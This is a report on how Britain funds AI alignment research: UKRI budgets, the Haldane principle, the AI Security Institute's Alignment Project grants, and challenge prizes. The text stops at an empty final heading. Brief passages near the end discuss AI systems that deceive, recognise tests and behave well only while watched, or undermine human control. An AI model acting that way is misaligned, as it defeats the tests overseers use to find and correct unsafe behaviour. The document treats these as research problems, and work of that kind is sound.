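Fellowships support people for several years, and training centres shape what doctoral students learn. In October 2026 UKRI announced 20 Turing AI Fellows, whose subjects range from personalised medicine to nuclear safety. It has also funded some training closer to alignment, including a doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London. UKRI's larger ambition is to spread the use of AI. In its 2026–27 delivery plan, it promises relevant AI training to at least 90 per cent of the doctoral students it funds.

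The same plan will also let councils give novelty more weight when scoring proposals in applicant-led schemes, with guidance due by January 2027. This could help unusual alignment ideas, provided the reviewers recognise them.

UKRI's £500 million R&D Missions Accelerator Programme brings ministers closest to the research. Westlake (2026), head of the Economic and Social Research Council, explained in *Applied research towards social goals* that programme staff work with a minister or another senior figure to define a problem, then turn it into challenges with measurable targets. In September 2026 Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, launched a £10 million programme on preventing violence against women and girls. UKRI expects projects that are not delivering to stop early. The approach resembles the ARPA model, except that a minister helps to choose the problem.

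### Where the Haldane principle came from

Richard Haldane chaired a committee on the organisation of government that reported in 1918. It advised that departments should run the research they needed for their own work, and that research of more general use should go to separate bodies under a minister with no large department's interests to defend. This advice covered where research should sit within government, but left open who should choose between scientists' proposals.

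The historian David Edgerton argued in *The "Haldane Principle" and Other Invented Traditions in Science Policy* (2009) that later politicians invented the Haldane principle, which he did not find in the Haldane report. He traced it to 1964, when the Conservative Quintin Hogg invoked Haldane against the new Labour government's plan to put industrial research under a Ministry of Technology.

Edgerton also pointed out that the councils had never controlled most public research. Figures in *UK science policy in transition*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, support him. In the early 1980s the councils handled less than 15 per cent of government research spending, while departments paid directly for defence, atomic energy and farming research. The councils' share reached about a third by 2015, largely because governments had withdrawn from applied work. The Haldane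 principle may still be a good rule despite being recent, but it can't be defended as a century of settled practice.

The most direct challenge to the Haldane principle came in 1971 from Lord Rothschild, a former head of research at Shell who ran the Cabinet Office's think tank. He proposed that applied research should have a customer, a government department that would say what it wanted and pay for it, and a contractor that would do the work if it could. He wanted departments to take over about a quarter of the medical, agricultural and environmental research councils' budgets and buy research with the money.

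Edward Heath's government accepted most of this, over loud protests from scientists. A bigger difficulty was that the health department, as the customer, had too few people who knew what medical research to order. In 1981 it returned the Medical Research Council's money. A government buying alignment research on Rothschild's terms would need officials who could specify what they wanted. Britain may have some in the AI Security Institute, but few other governments do.

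### What the 2017 Act protects

In December 2010 the science minister, David Willetts, told Parliament that the government took the Haldane principle to mean that researchers should decide on individual proposals through peer review. He added that ministers should not decide how a council sets priorities within its own budget.

Parliament first put the principle into law in section 103 of the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, and the legal version is weaker. When the secretary of state makes a grant to UKRI or gives it directions about spending, they must "have regard to" the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are "best taken following an evaluation of the quality and likely impact". The section mentions peer review only as an example of such an evaluation.

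This protects a proposal from being accepted or rejected without an assessment of its merits, which is a safeguard at level 3, but it has gaps. A minister who must have regard to a principle has to weigh it, but may decide that something else matters more. Willetts's phrase about researchers themselves is no longer included, so an official could read the reviews and choose which proposals to fund. And because "likely impact" counts, a council can score proposals partly on their usefulness to the government's aims.

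Ministers keep levels 1 and 2. They set the total, divide it between fields and name the themes. The Act also lets the secretary of state direct how UKRI allocates or spends its grant, and UKRI must comply, as Jones noted on Soft Machines. Section 103 doesn't mention telescopes, laboratories or the freedom to publish. It applies only to UKRI, so it doesn't cover ARIA or the AI Security Institute.

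A minister could therefore lawfully order UKRI to spend £100 million on alignment, but an order to give the money to a particular team that nobody had assessed would be very hard to defend.

### The Big Society dispute

A dispute in 2011 shows how much depends on the wording. That March the Guardian alleged that the Arts and Humanities Research Council had agreed, in a deal to protect its funding, to study the "Big Society", David Cameron's slogan for giving volunteers and local groups a larger part in public life. According to the extract that Bournemouth University posted for its staff, the council would spend a "significant" amount on the subject after the government had "clarified" the Haldane principle.

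The council flatly denied it. It said no minister had instructed it and that the Connected Communities programme was older than Cameron's government. But the council had put the slogan in its published plan and refused to take it out. Thousands of academics signed a petition, and about forty of the council's reviewers resigned.

No one ever produced an order from a minister. Such an order would have broken the principle as Willetts had stated it three months earlier, because it would have set priorities within a council's own budget. It would not have broken the 2017 version, as long as reviewers still assessed every proposal. Neither version covers the other possibility, that the council used the prime minister's phrase unprompted, hoping to please him.

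### The buckets

UKRI used to give each council a budget, and the council decided how much to spend on themes and how much on applicants' own ideas. Since April 2026, most of the money has come to councils already divided by purpose. The three main purposes, which Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, called "buckets", are curiosity-driven research, government priorities and support for innovative companies. A fourth budget covers shared needs such as training and infrastructure. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* divides £38.6 billion among the four budgets over four years.

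| £ million | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Curiosity-driven research** | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% |
| Applicant-led grants, all councils | 815 | 866 | +6% |
| Applicant-led grants, EPSRC | 292 | 295 | +1% |
| **Government priorities** | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13% |
| AI | 143 | 397 | +178% |
| **Innovative companies** | 1,638 | 1,945 | +19% |
| AI | 101 | 127 | +26% |
| **Shared needs** | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11% |
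| **Total** | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8% |

With inflation at 2 per cent a year, the curiosity-driven bucket would lose about 6 per cent of its value by 2029–30. Part of the loss is an accounting change, because UKRI is moving some university funding to other buckets. About 60 per cent of the bucket goes to English universities as block grants for research rather than for specific projects. Applicants with their own ideas compete for £3.3 billion over the four years, less than a tenth of UKRI's budget.

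On paper, the annual budget for applicant-led research keeps up with inflation, but UKRI is holding back £43 million of the final year's money for emerging priorities and has not yet allocated it to any council. EPSRC's share falls by about 5 per cent in real terms. Meanwhile, the AI budget under government priorities grows from half the size of EPSRC's applicant-led budget to a third larger than it, although EPSRC has to fund chemistry, mathematics and engineering as well as computing.

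The growth is therefore in programmes where UKRI and government choose the problems together. Government officials, UKRI staff and independent experts sit on each programme's board. ARIA's funding is also growing quickly, from £220 million a year to £400 million by 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI's annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*.

The changeover disrupted ordinary grants. UKRI had warned of pauses while it prepared the new budgets, and it held back some calls in early 2026. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, wrote in the *Open letter to research and innovation community July 2026* (2026) that more than 120 competitions were open by July. Section 103 offers no protection against a pause, because a pause does not involve rejecting a proposal. But a young researcher whose contract runs out during one may have to find other work.

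### Kendall's defence and the reply

Liz Kendall, then science secretary, defended the plan in a November 2025 speech covered by Times Higher Education's *Kendall* (2025). She said the 1918 report had called for independent bodies to do public research, and that politicians from the 1960s onwards had misread this as a complete separation between research and public policy. Edgerton's history largely supports her, and so does the 2017 Act.

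Kendall's case for concentrating the money is weaker. She compared research to Olympic sport, where Britain won more medals after giving the most money to its best-performing sports. Sports funders know which events the next Games will include and can count the medals. A British government that had backed only its strongest research fields in 2010 would have spent nothing on alignment, which hardly existed then.

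Few critics accused Kendall of breaking the law. Bridges pointed to the real-terms decline in funding for curiosity-driven research. In Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025), Paul Howarth, president-elect of the Institute of Physics, warned against hasty cuts to early-stage research. Salmon (2026), in *The future relationship between politics and research in the UK*, objected to Vallance's statement that the government would put more into curiosity-driven research "when economic conditions allow", because he thought it made funding researchers' own ideas sound like a luxury.

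Ministers are also responsible for the councils' tight budgets. According to CaSE, Chapman told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that most councils' budgets were flat and that the science department and the Treasury had ultimately decided this.

Kendall was right about what the Haldane principle permits, but as her critics correctly said, it gives little protection to a researcher whose problem no programme covers. The damage so far is modest, because a 5 per cent loss at EPSRC over three years makes the competition harder but leaves it open.

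### Jodrell Bank and the autumn of 2026

A dispute over radio telescopes soon tested the same boundary. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, which pays for Britain's telescopes and particle physics, has a flat core budget of about £840 million a year and rising energy and labour costs. In July 2026 UKRI announced that public funding for e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes connected to Jodrell Bank near Manchester, would end after March 2028. UKRI said the decision followed "a rigorous prioritization process" (Lawless, 2026, *The future of the UK's renowned Lovell radio telescope is in question*).

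On 1 September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised the House of Commons he would find a way to save Jodrell Bank. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper replied in *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?* (2026) that this was no way to set scientific priorities, because if the council had to find the £2.8 million for e-MERLIN from the same total budget, it would cut something just as good with less political support.

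Nine days after the promise, a government spokeswoman told the House of Lords that the funding would not continue beyond the current agreement, as Hansard's *Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2026) records. By October the University of Manchester was looking for money elsewhere, according to Times Higher Education's *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge* (2026).

Section 103 would not have stopped Burnham from rescuing the telescope network, because it covers only research proposals. Custom restrains ministers more than section 103 does. Salmon wrote in late November that successive secretaries of state had declined to overrule funding decisions, even when doing so would have made them look good. He also warned that the arrangement depends on goodwill and that a future government could abandon it.

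The government structure around UKRI changed in July, when Burnham's government abolished the science department and split its duties between the Cabinet Office and two other departments, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) describes. Every other council will delay some activity over the next three years to help pay for the facilities council, according to Chapman's UKRI letter. Alignment researchers may therefore lose grant opportunities because of the cost of telescopes and particle physics.

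### How much of the AI money is for alignment?

UKRI plans to spend £1.58 billion on AI from the two buckets for priorities and companies, but its budget has no separate line for alignment. In its strategy for 2026 to 2031, UKRI (2026) names six priorities for AI. Five concern developing the technology, using it in research, teaching people to work with it, spreading its economic and social benefits, and building data and computing facilities. Alignment fits most naturally under the sixth, "responsible and trustworthy AI", but researchers also use that phrase for work on privacy, bias and regulation.

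The emphasis is on adopting AI, which UKRI calls "central to achieving our mission", and the spending that ministers have advertised fits that emphasis. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* lists up to £137 million for scientific discovery with AI, starting with new drugs, and £36 million to upgrade a supercomputer at Cambridge. Alignment researchers might get time on the supercomputer, but ministers are not funding the upgrade for that purpose.

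If UKRI split the £1.58 billion equally between its six priorities, responsible AI would receive about £260 million over four years, and alignment only part of that. Nothing suggests that UKRI intends an equal split. Alignment is more likely to receive a few per cent of the total, though this is a guess. UKRI could provide an actual figure by labelling its grants.

Ministers have given safety money more openly to a body outside the councils, the AI Security Institute, which receives £240 million in the same settlement, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. The money pays for the institute's own testing and research as well as for outside work. The institute, not UKRI, runs the Alignment Project, so section 103 does not apply to the most visible British grants for alignment.

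### A council call for safety

A research council can ask for safety research directly, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) did in 2023 when it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme part-funded by the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. NSF uses expert panels much as British councils do, but its programme officers treat the panel's view as advice when they recommend awards.

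Like Dalrymple a year later, NSF recognized the limits of testing a finite set of cases, but it doubted that anyone could prove a learning system safe for every input. It let applicants instead test their systems in realistic but deliberately pessimistic conditions. The call also invited work on monitoring systems in use and on reverse-engineering what a model has learned. Every team had to state exactly what its system guaranteed and support the claim with proof or rigorous evidence. This was less ambitious than building a gatekeeper for superhuman AI, but an ordinary university group could attempt it.

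NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in autumn 2023. Many went to research on controlling robots, vehicles and power systems, where engineers had studied safety for decades. Fewer concerned large language models, which cause most of the present worry. NSF had chosen the theme, but applicants proposed problems they already knew how to work on.

A second deadline followed in January 2024, and NSF does not appear to have invited a third round. Teams with grants could continue, but others who had moved into safety research because of the call had to seek funding elsewhere. The closest successor, AI Forge, offers shorter awards.

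## What happened when Britain opened a fund for alignment research?

On 30 July 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. As in a research council's targeted call, the government chose the problem and independent experts reviewed the final proposals. But AISI's researchers also screened the applications and helped the most promising applicants revise their proposals, which made their role closer to a programme director's.

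### An agenda for other disciplines

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hoped to attract people who had never worked on AI, so it suggested that they go straight to the part of its agenda written for their own discipline. It arranged these parts roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Some were much more detailed than others, and AISI asked readers not to treat the detail as a sign of importance, because it mostly reflected what the staff and their collaborators had worked on so far. Applicants could still guess from the level of detail which ideas the reviewers would find familiar.

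AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) stated no preference between theory and experiment, or between short-term and long-term results. The fund would also consider policy studies, computer security and data privacy if applicants could connect them to the risks of AI. At level 2, then, the government had chosen alignment but left open which approach to it was best.

Researchers in any country could apply through a university, a non-profit or a company. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most doctoral students. AISI welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, but warned career changers that it was less likely to approve them without evidence of successful work in the field. In practice, these terms favoured established researchers, such as economists, over talented beginners.

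### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first application to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. AISI checked each applicant's eligibility and passed the form to "research sponsors", who judged the proposal on five criteria, all of which it had to meet: relevance, feasibility, novelty, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver it.

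AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 of them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a research sponsor, who could comment on the methods, risks and budget. The sponsors also worked on each project's "theory of change", its account of how the research would make AI safer. An economist who knows a lot about incentives but little about training AI models would need that help. But it also gave AISI's researchers a chance to pull the proposals toward their own view of alignment before any independent reviewer read them.

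AISI barred sponsors from the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". Independent reviewers assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. The fund supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

These safeguards came late in the process. About 700 of the 740 unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage, before the independent panel was involved. AISI's *How to apply* scheduled the first results for one week after the deadline. If AISI kept to that schedule and most applications arrived near the deadline, the sponsors had to review about 160 each working day.

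AISI also said it would not give unsuccessful applicants individual feedback, whereas EPSRC applicants can read and answer their reviews. Without feedback, a rejected newcomer could not tell whether the idea was wrong, already familiar to specialists or just poorly explained. Rejected applicants could try again in a second round, so it mattered more to them than to the winners.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and most projects would last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. Unlike a standard research council grant, these grants covered all eligible costs. However, AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after the team had reported on its milestones, so a small non-profit had to find money elsewhere for the first salaries.

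Grantees would own what they invented, though the fund took a free licence to use it. AISI said it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the project and its backer. A team testing whether a safety method fails would want a firmer promise at level 4 before it started.

### Who paid

The fund started with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services. By February 2026, new backers had helped raise the total to £27 million.

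| | Backers at launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public and research bodies | AISI, UKRI, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Technology companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

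OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million total, about a fifth. The announcements give no amounts for Anthropic or Microsoft, so we cannot calculate how much was public money.

OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would not influence the selection process and would pay for additional projects the fund had already vetted. This is believable because OpenAI joined after the applications were in. Anthropic, however, had backed the fund from the start, and the fund's rules let each backer score applications by its own criteria. Those rules gave companies a possible say at level 3, whether or not any of them used it to favour research they liked.

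### Three of the sixty projects

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it, so the system can separate facts from opinions. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which people can read. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible because it expects a system with few aims to have less reason to deceive anyone.

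Bengio also sat on the Alignment Project's advisory board, whose stated job was to guide the fund's research focus. AISI had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. It didn't explain in its announcement of the grant how it handled this one.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people with their own aims and private information to behave as the designer wants. They and their colleagues are applying it to AI systems. One part of the project models how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another concerns memory, because developers can make an AI system forget. A tester could present a system with the same temptation a thousand times and erase its memory after each trial, which an employer can't do with an employee.

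Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many different settings of those numbers can fit the training data equally well, and nobody can reliably predict which one today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca previously developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The Stanford team will test it on larger models and see whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. The team also hopes to make training faster and models better. If it succeeds, AI companies could use the results to build more capable systems, whether or not those systems are safer.

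These three projects share almost no assumptions, which is good in a portfolio if nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. It is harder to say how much of the research the fund caused. The budget section of the short form included a question about why applicants needed the money, but unlike ARIA's rules, none of the five criteria tested whether the work would have happened anyway. The fund probably changed what Bergemann and Morris work on more than what LawZero works on, since LawZero exists to build safe AI.

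### What the competition cost

Of the 800 applicants, 101 (about 13 per cent) reached the shortlist. Sixty of those (59 per cent) won a grant, for an overall success rate of 7.5 per cent. The grants totalled £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. If that total included the full £5 million in computing credits, the average in cash was nearer £370,000.

The extra money also improved shortlisted applicants' chances. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects at £450,000 each, or a third of the shortlist.

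Nobody has published how long the applications took to write. Suppose each short form took five days of work and each full proposal took 20, the equivalent of one person working full-time for the four weeks allowed.

| Person-days of work | Two stages | Full proposals only |
|---|---|---|
| Short forms | 800 × 5 = 4,000 | 0 |
| Full proposals | 101 × 20 = 2,020 | 800 × 20 = 16,000 |
| Total | 6,020 | 16,000 |
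| Per funded project | 100 | 267 |

On these assumptions, the two-stage process saved nearly 10,000 days of work, or about 45 years of one person's working time. It would still save time unless the short form took more than 17 days instead of the assumed five, and nobody should need that long to write 1,200 words. But the saving is probably smaller than the table shows, because many of the 800 would not have applied if they had needed to write a full proposal first.

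Even so, unsuccessful applicants did three-quarters of the work of applying, about 4,500 days. ARIA's cancelled £18 million competition, with its much longer bids, would have taken each bidder far more time.

### How fast was it?

AISI announced the grants on 20 February 2026, 205 days after it opened the call. AI changed a great deal in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's estimate that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and count a task length as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time. Over 205 days, or 6.74 months, that rate gives:

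growth = 2^(6.74 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.7

If an AI system could handle one-hour tasks when the call opened, its successor would be able to handle tasks of nearly four hours by the time the winners were announced.

The calculation overstates the delay because AISI made its decisions before the announcement. It had planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025. If it notified them on 19 November, selection took 112 days, which is quick by the standards of British research councils, and the growth was about twofold. METR's rate is also a November 2026 estimate for software tasks, and progress may have been slower when AISI was choosing projects.

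The length of the projects matters more than the time taken to select them. At the same rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold during a one-year grant and a hundredfold during a two-year one. Selecting projects a month faster would help only a little, since task length grows by about 21 per cent in a month. A better remedy is to let teams change their models and questions as they go, as Dalrymple planned to do with his theorists at ARIA. Theoretical work such as Bergemann and Morris's should also stay useful longer than experiments on one particular model.

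Few results are in so far, and a one-year project that started in early 2026 would not finish until 2027. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came out in September 2026. Midtraining comes between a model's general training on text and its final training as an assistant, and some researchers use it to teach the model how its developers want it to behave. In March, OpenAI had published a study of how well this carries over to new situations, so the paper is an example of outside researchers testing a method that interests the companies. The team also had a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, so it is hard to know how much credit the Alignment Project deserves. The researchers used AI, under their supervision, to help develop ideas and run the experiments.

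### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026, and it still expected this in March. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme as "unlikely" that year, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. AISI does not appear to have opened a new call for alignment research by early December. The older schemes on its *Grants* page are no substitute. The Challenge Fund offers at most £200,000 per project and covers subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse. An earlier programme made 20 grants for protecting infrastructure and society from AI failures.

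AISI did not give a reason on the page. One likely cause is that it had lost some of the people who ran the fund. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would remain an adviser. He called AISI his favourite job so far and thought working inside government had become easier.

When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take", because the companies' safety teams try only a narrow range of strategies and independent groups might find others that work.

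In June 2026, he and colleagues from AISI's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to start a non-profit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). They later renamed it Resolution. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to use AI to speed up research on the theory of alignment. Before anyone trains a superhuman system, the founders want reasons to expect it to be safe. They chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because they thought this would make it easier to speak out if they find that alignment is very hard.

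Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift, the total is about £120 million, more than four times the whole Alignment Project. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. That speed can't fairly be compared with AISI's, because Coefficient Giving was judging one group with well-known leaders, while AISI was sorting through 800 applications. But a funder that only backs people it already knows would be unlikely to find an economist with a new idea.

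The Alignment Project spread its money over 60 separate teams, whereas Resolution's founders argue that researchers with different approaches should work closely together. Their reason is that groups that exchange ideas only every six months will have few chances to learn from one another if superintelligence is a few years away. Their argument is close to Polanyi's jigsaw argument. The disadvantage is that one organisation with one main funder can make the same mistake in all its research at once. Resolution plans to reduce this risk by giving its research directors substantial freedom to choose their subjects and whom they hire.

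Resolution is not an alternative for most of the people AISI rejected. It has a small budget for outside grants, but it plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need much mentoring. Its founders acknowledged that this could leave fewer opportunities for early-career researchers, who may leave the field without them.

Meanwhile, public and corporate support for AI safety in Britain has grown. On 15 October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced $250 million of computing power for AI safety research over five years. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) described this as a donation of $50 million a year. Computing power helps existing teams, but it doesn't pay salaries.

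Nine days later, the government promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said the money was for research, technical standards and testing new AI systems, and did not mention grants to outside researchers. AISI still had an alignment team that autumn and was recruiting for it, according to its *Current openings at AI Security Institute*. A second round as large as the first would use less than a quarter of the new money, even if no company or philanthropist contributed.

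## When can a challenge prize buy alignment research?

AISI's reviewers had to choose 60 projects from 800 applications before anyone had done the research. The sponsor of a challenge prize pays afterwards but has to recognise success, which is difficult in alignment.

### What the sponsor has to know

In *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), the economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and contracts as ways of paying for research. He assumed that researchers often know more than the government about the costs and prospects of their work. The best instrument then depends on what researchers and the government each know, and on how much effort rival teams waste by duplicating one another's work.

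Patents work well when the government can't tell what an invention is worth, because what customers pay reveals its value. But the inventor can charge a monopoly price, so fewer people use the invention. Patents would therefore be a poor fit for a method of keeping AI under control, which the public wants every developer to adopt. Under a contract, the government decides how many teams work on a problem and can avoid paying for the same work twice, but it has to know whom to hire. With a prize, researchers judge their own chances, and the sponsor can require the winner to share the result. But the sponsor has to decide how much to pay for success, and can't easily control how many teams try.

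A prize therefore suits a sponsor who can state and verify the goal but does not know who can reach it or how. *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026*, which promotes the method, likewise argues that a clear target with a free choice of approach gives a chance to "long shots, radical ideas and unusual suspects". The sponsor also keeps the prize money if everyone fails. *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, points out that entrants bear the financial risk instead, and treats prizes as a supplement to ordinary research funding.

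### A £10 million example

Suppose a government offers £10 million for solving an alignment problem. Twenty equally good teams enter, and there is a 60 per cent chance that one of them wins. Each team can expect:

(0.6 × £10 million) ÷ 20 = £300,000

A team whose research would cost £200,000 has a reason to enter, but a team that needs £450,000, the average Alignment Project grant, does not. Even the cheaper team has only a 3 per cent chance of winning, so it will probably lose its £200,000. A large company can afford that risk more easily than a university group that has to pay salaries every month.

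Varying the number of teams illustrates Wright's worry about duplication. Suppose the teams work independently, so that each has about a 4.5 per cent chance of solving the problem, and that a solution is worth £10 million to the public.

| Teams | Chance that anyone succeeds | Expected winnings per team | Expected public value added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | £409,000 | £373,000 |
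| 10 | 37% | £368,000 | £296,000 |
| 20 | 60% | £300,000 | £188,000 |
| 40 | 84% | £210,000 | £75,000 |

The twentieth team expects to win £300,000 but adds only £188,000 of value, because some of its winnings would otherwise have gone to another team that also solved the problem. If its research costs £250,000, it will enter even though the public would be better off if it stayed out.

The conclusion reverses if a solution is worth much more than the prize. If a solution is worth £50 million, the twentieth team adds about £940,000, and the public would gain if several more teams entered, but they can't afford to compete. Alignment is probably closer to this case, for the reasons Nelson and Arrow gave.

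The sponsor can attract more expensive teams by paying some of their costs in advance. A team that needs £450,000 would break even with £150,000 up front. Britain's Manchester Prize, for AI that serves the public good, works this way. In its first round, on energy and the environment, ten finalists received £100,000 each before competing for £1 million, according to the UK government's *British AI pioneers share £1 million in prizes*. The second round, on clean energy, added up to £60,000 of computing per finalist, according to Manchester Prize's *About Round Two*. That brought the organisers' commitment to as much as £1.6 million for finalists, plus £1 million for the winner. But choosing the finalists required some of the judgement about people and projects that a pure prize avoids.

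### Ploughs, programming and desert races

The best historical evidence comes from farm machinery. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Some 15,000 inventions competed, and nearly 2,000 won awards. For part of that time the society rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether inventors were already making progress in them. This helped the economists separate the effect of the prizes from the society's tendency to offer them in fields that were already active.

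They found that prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents at the time, and that these effects did not come only from existing inventors changing subject. Medals had more effect than money. They helped manufacturers advertise their ploughs, but most alignment researchers have nothing to sell, so a medal might do less for them.

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani studied how many competitors a sponsor should admit. They analysed 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve the same problem. Adding competitors reduced the typical contestant's effort but made it more likely that someone would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more on straightforward problems, while extra competitors improved the best result on problems where the right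 approach was uncertain.

Alignment research involves a lot of uncertainty, which favours an open contest. But TopCoder's problems take hours rather than years, and a computer can check the answers. The study is therefore better evidence about how many people to admit than about whether an expensive research prize will work.

DARPA took on a larger problem in March 2004, when it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles took part, and the best covered just over seven miles. DARPA kept the money and doubled the prize. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a new 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours.

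Those 19 months are the most famous argument for prizes, but without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of the progress the prize caused. The teams also spent their own and their sponsors' money, so the result cost more than the $2 million purse. But DARPA had a goal that nobody could dispute, since a vehicle that had only learned to look good to the judges would not have finished the desert course.

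DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, shows how a sponsor can create such a goal for software. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in widely used programs, so it knew what the systems should find. It also tested whether each program still worked after the repair, since deleting a faulty feature would otherwise count as fixing it. In the final, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted.

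DARPA paid out the money much earlier than in the desert races. It gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part and seven semi-final winners $2 million each, so it had paid $21 million of the $29.5 million total, about 70 per cent, before the final began. The top three finalists shared the remaining $8.5 million.

### Prizes scored by formula

Alignment as a whole has no clear test for choosing a winner, but some sponsors have looked for smaller goals that a computer can score. The clearest example is the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, opened in June 2026. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) asked contestants to predict a neural network's average output from its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

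The networks are simple ones with random weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Take a single neuron with two random inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and weights of 3 and 4. The total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is:

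5 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Researchers can find this value without running the neuron. They could instead estimate it by sampling, which means running the neuron on random inputs and averaging the outputs. An estimate from ten thousand runs would typically be off by about 0.03, and making the error ten times smaller would take a million runs.

In a network with many layers, the exact formula no longer works because the inputs to later layers depend on one another and stop following bell curves. ARC's existing methods beat sampling when the layers are very wide, but break down as the number of layers grows. The contest began with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and had reached 32 layers by the first prize phase, according to jamesrahenry's blog post *Predicting a network without running*. Contestants have a fixed computing budget that is too small to win by brute force, and the entry with the lowest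 average squared error wins.

The contest is relevant to alignment because a probability is also an average. To measure how often an AI system would undermine human control, one could score each situation 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, then take the mean. Ordinary testing estimates this mean by sampling. If the system misbehaves in one situation in a billion, a million random tests will miss the problem 99.9 per cent of the time. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, explains that a capable system may also recognise a test and behave well. Estimating the mean from the system's weights avoids this because there is no test to recognise. Dalrymple wanted to solve the same problem at ARIA with proofs, whereas ARC would accept good estimates.

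ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes, and the total across two phases later rose above $150,000. Some of the money rewards the best score and some the algorithmic idea that ARC likes most, so even this contest relies partly on judgement. ARC encourages contestants to use AI, and one entrant reported that language models had done almost all the work on an entry, including trying 69 approaches that failed. Cheap AI labour could make prizes in general more attractive, because more teams can afford to enter when an attempt costs a few thousand pounds instead of a few hundred thousand. ARC does not appear to have announced any winners by early December 2026.

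### A good score without safety

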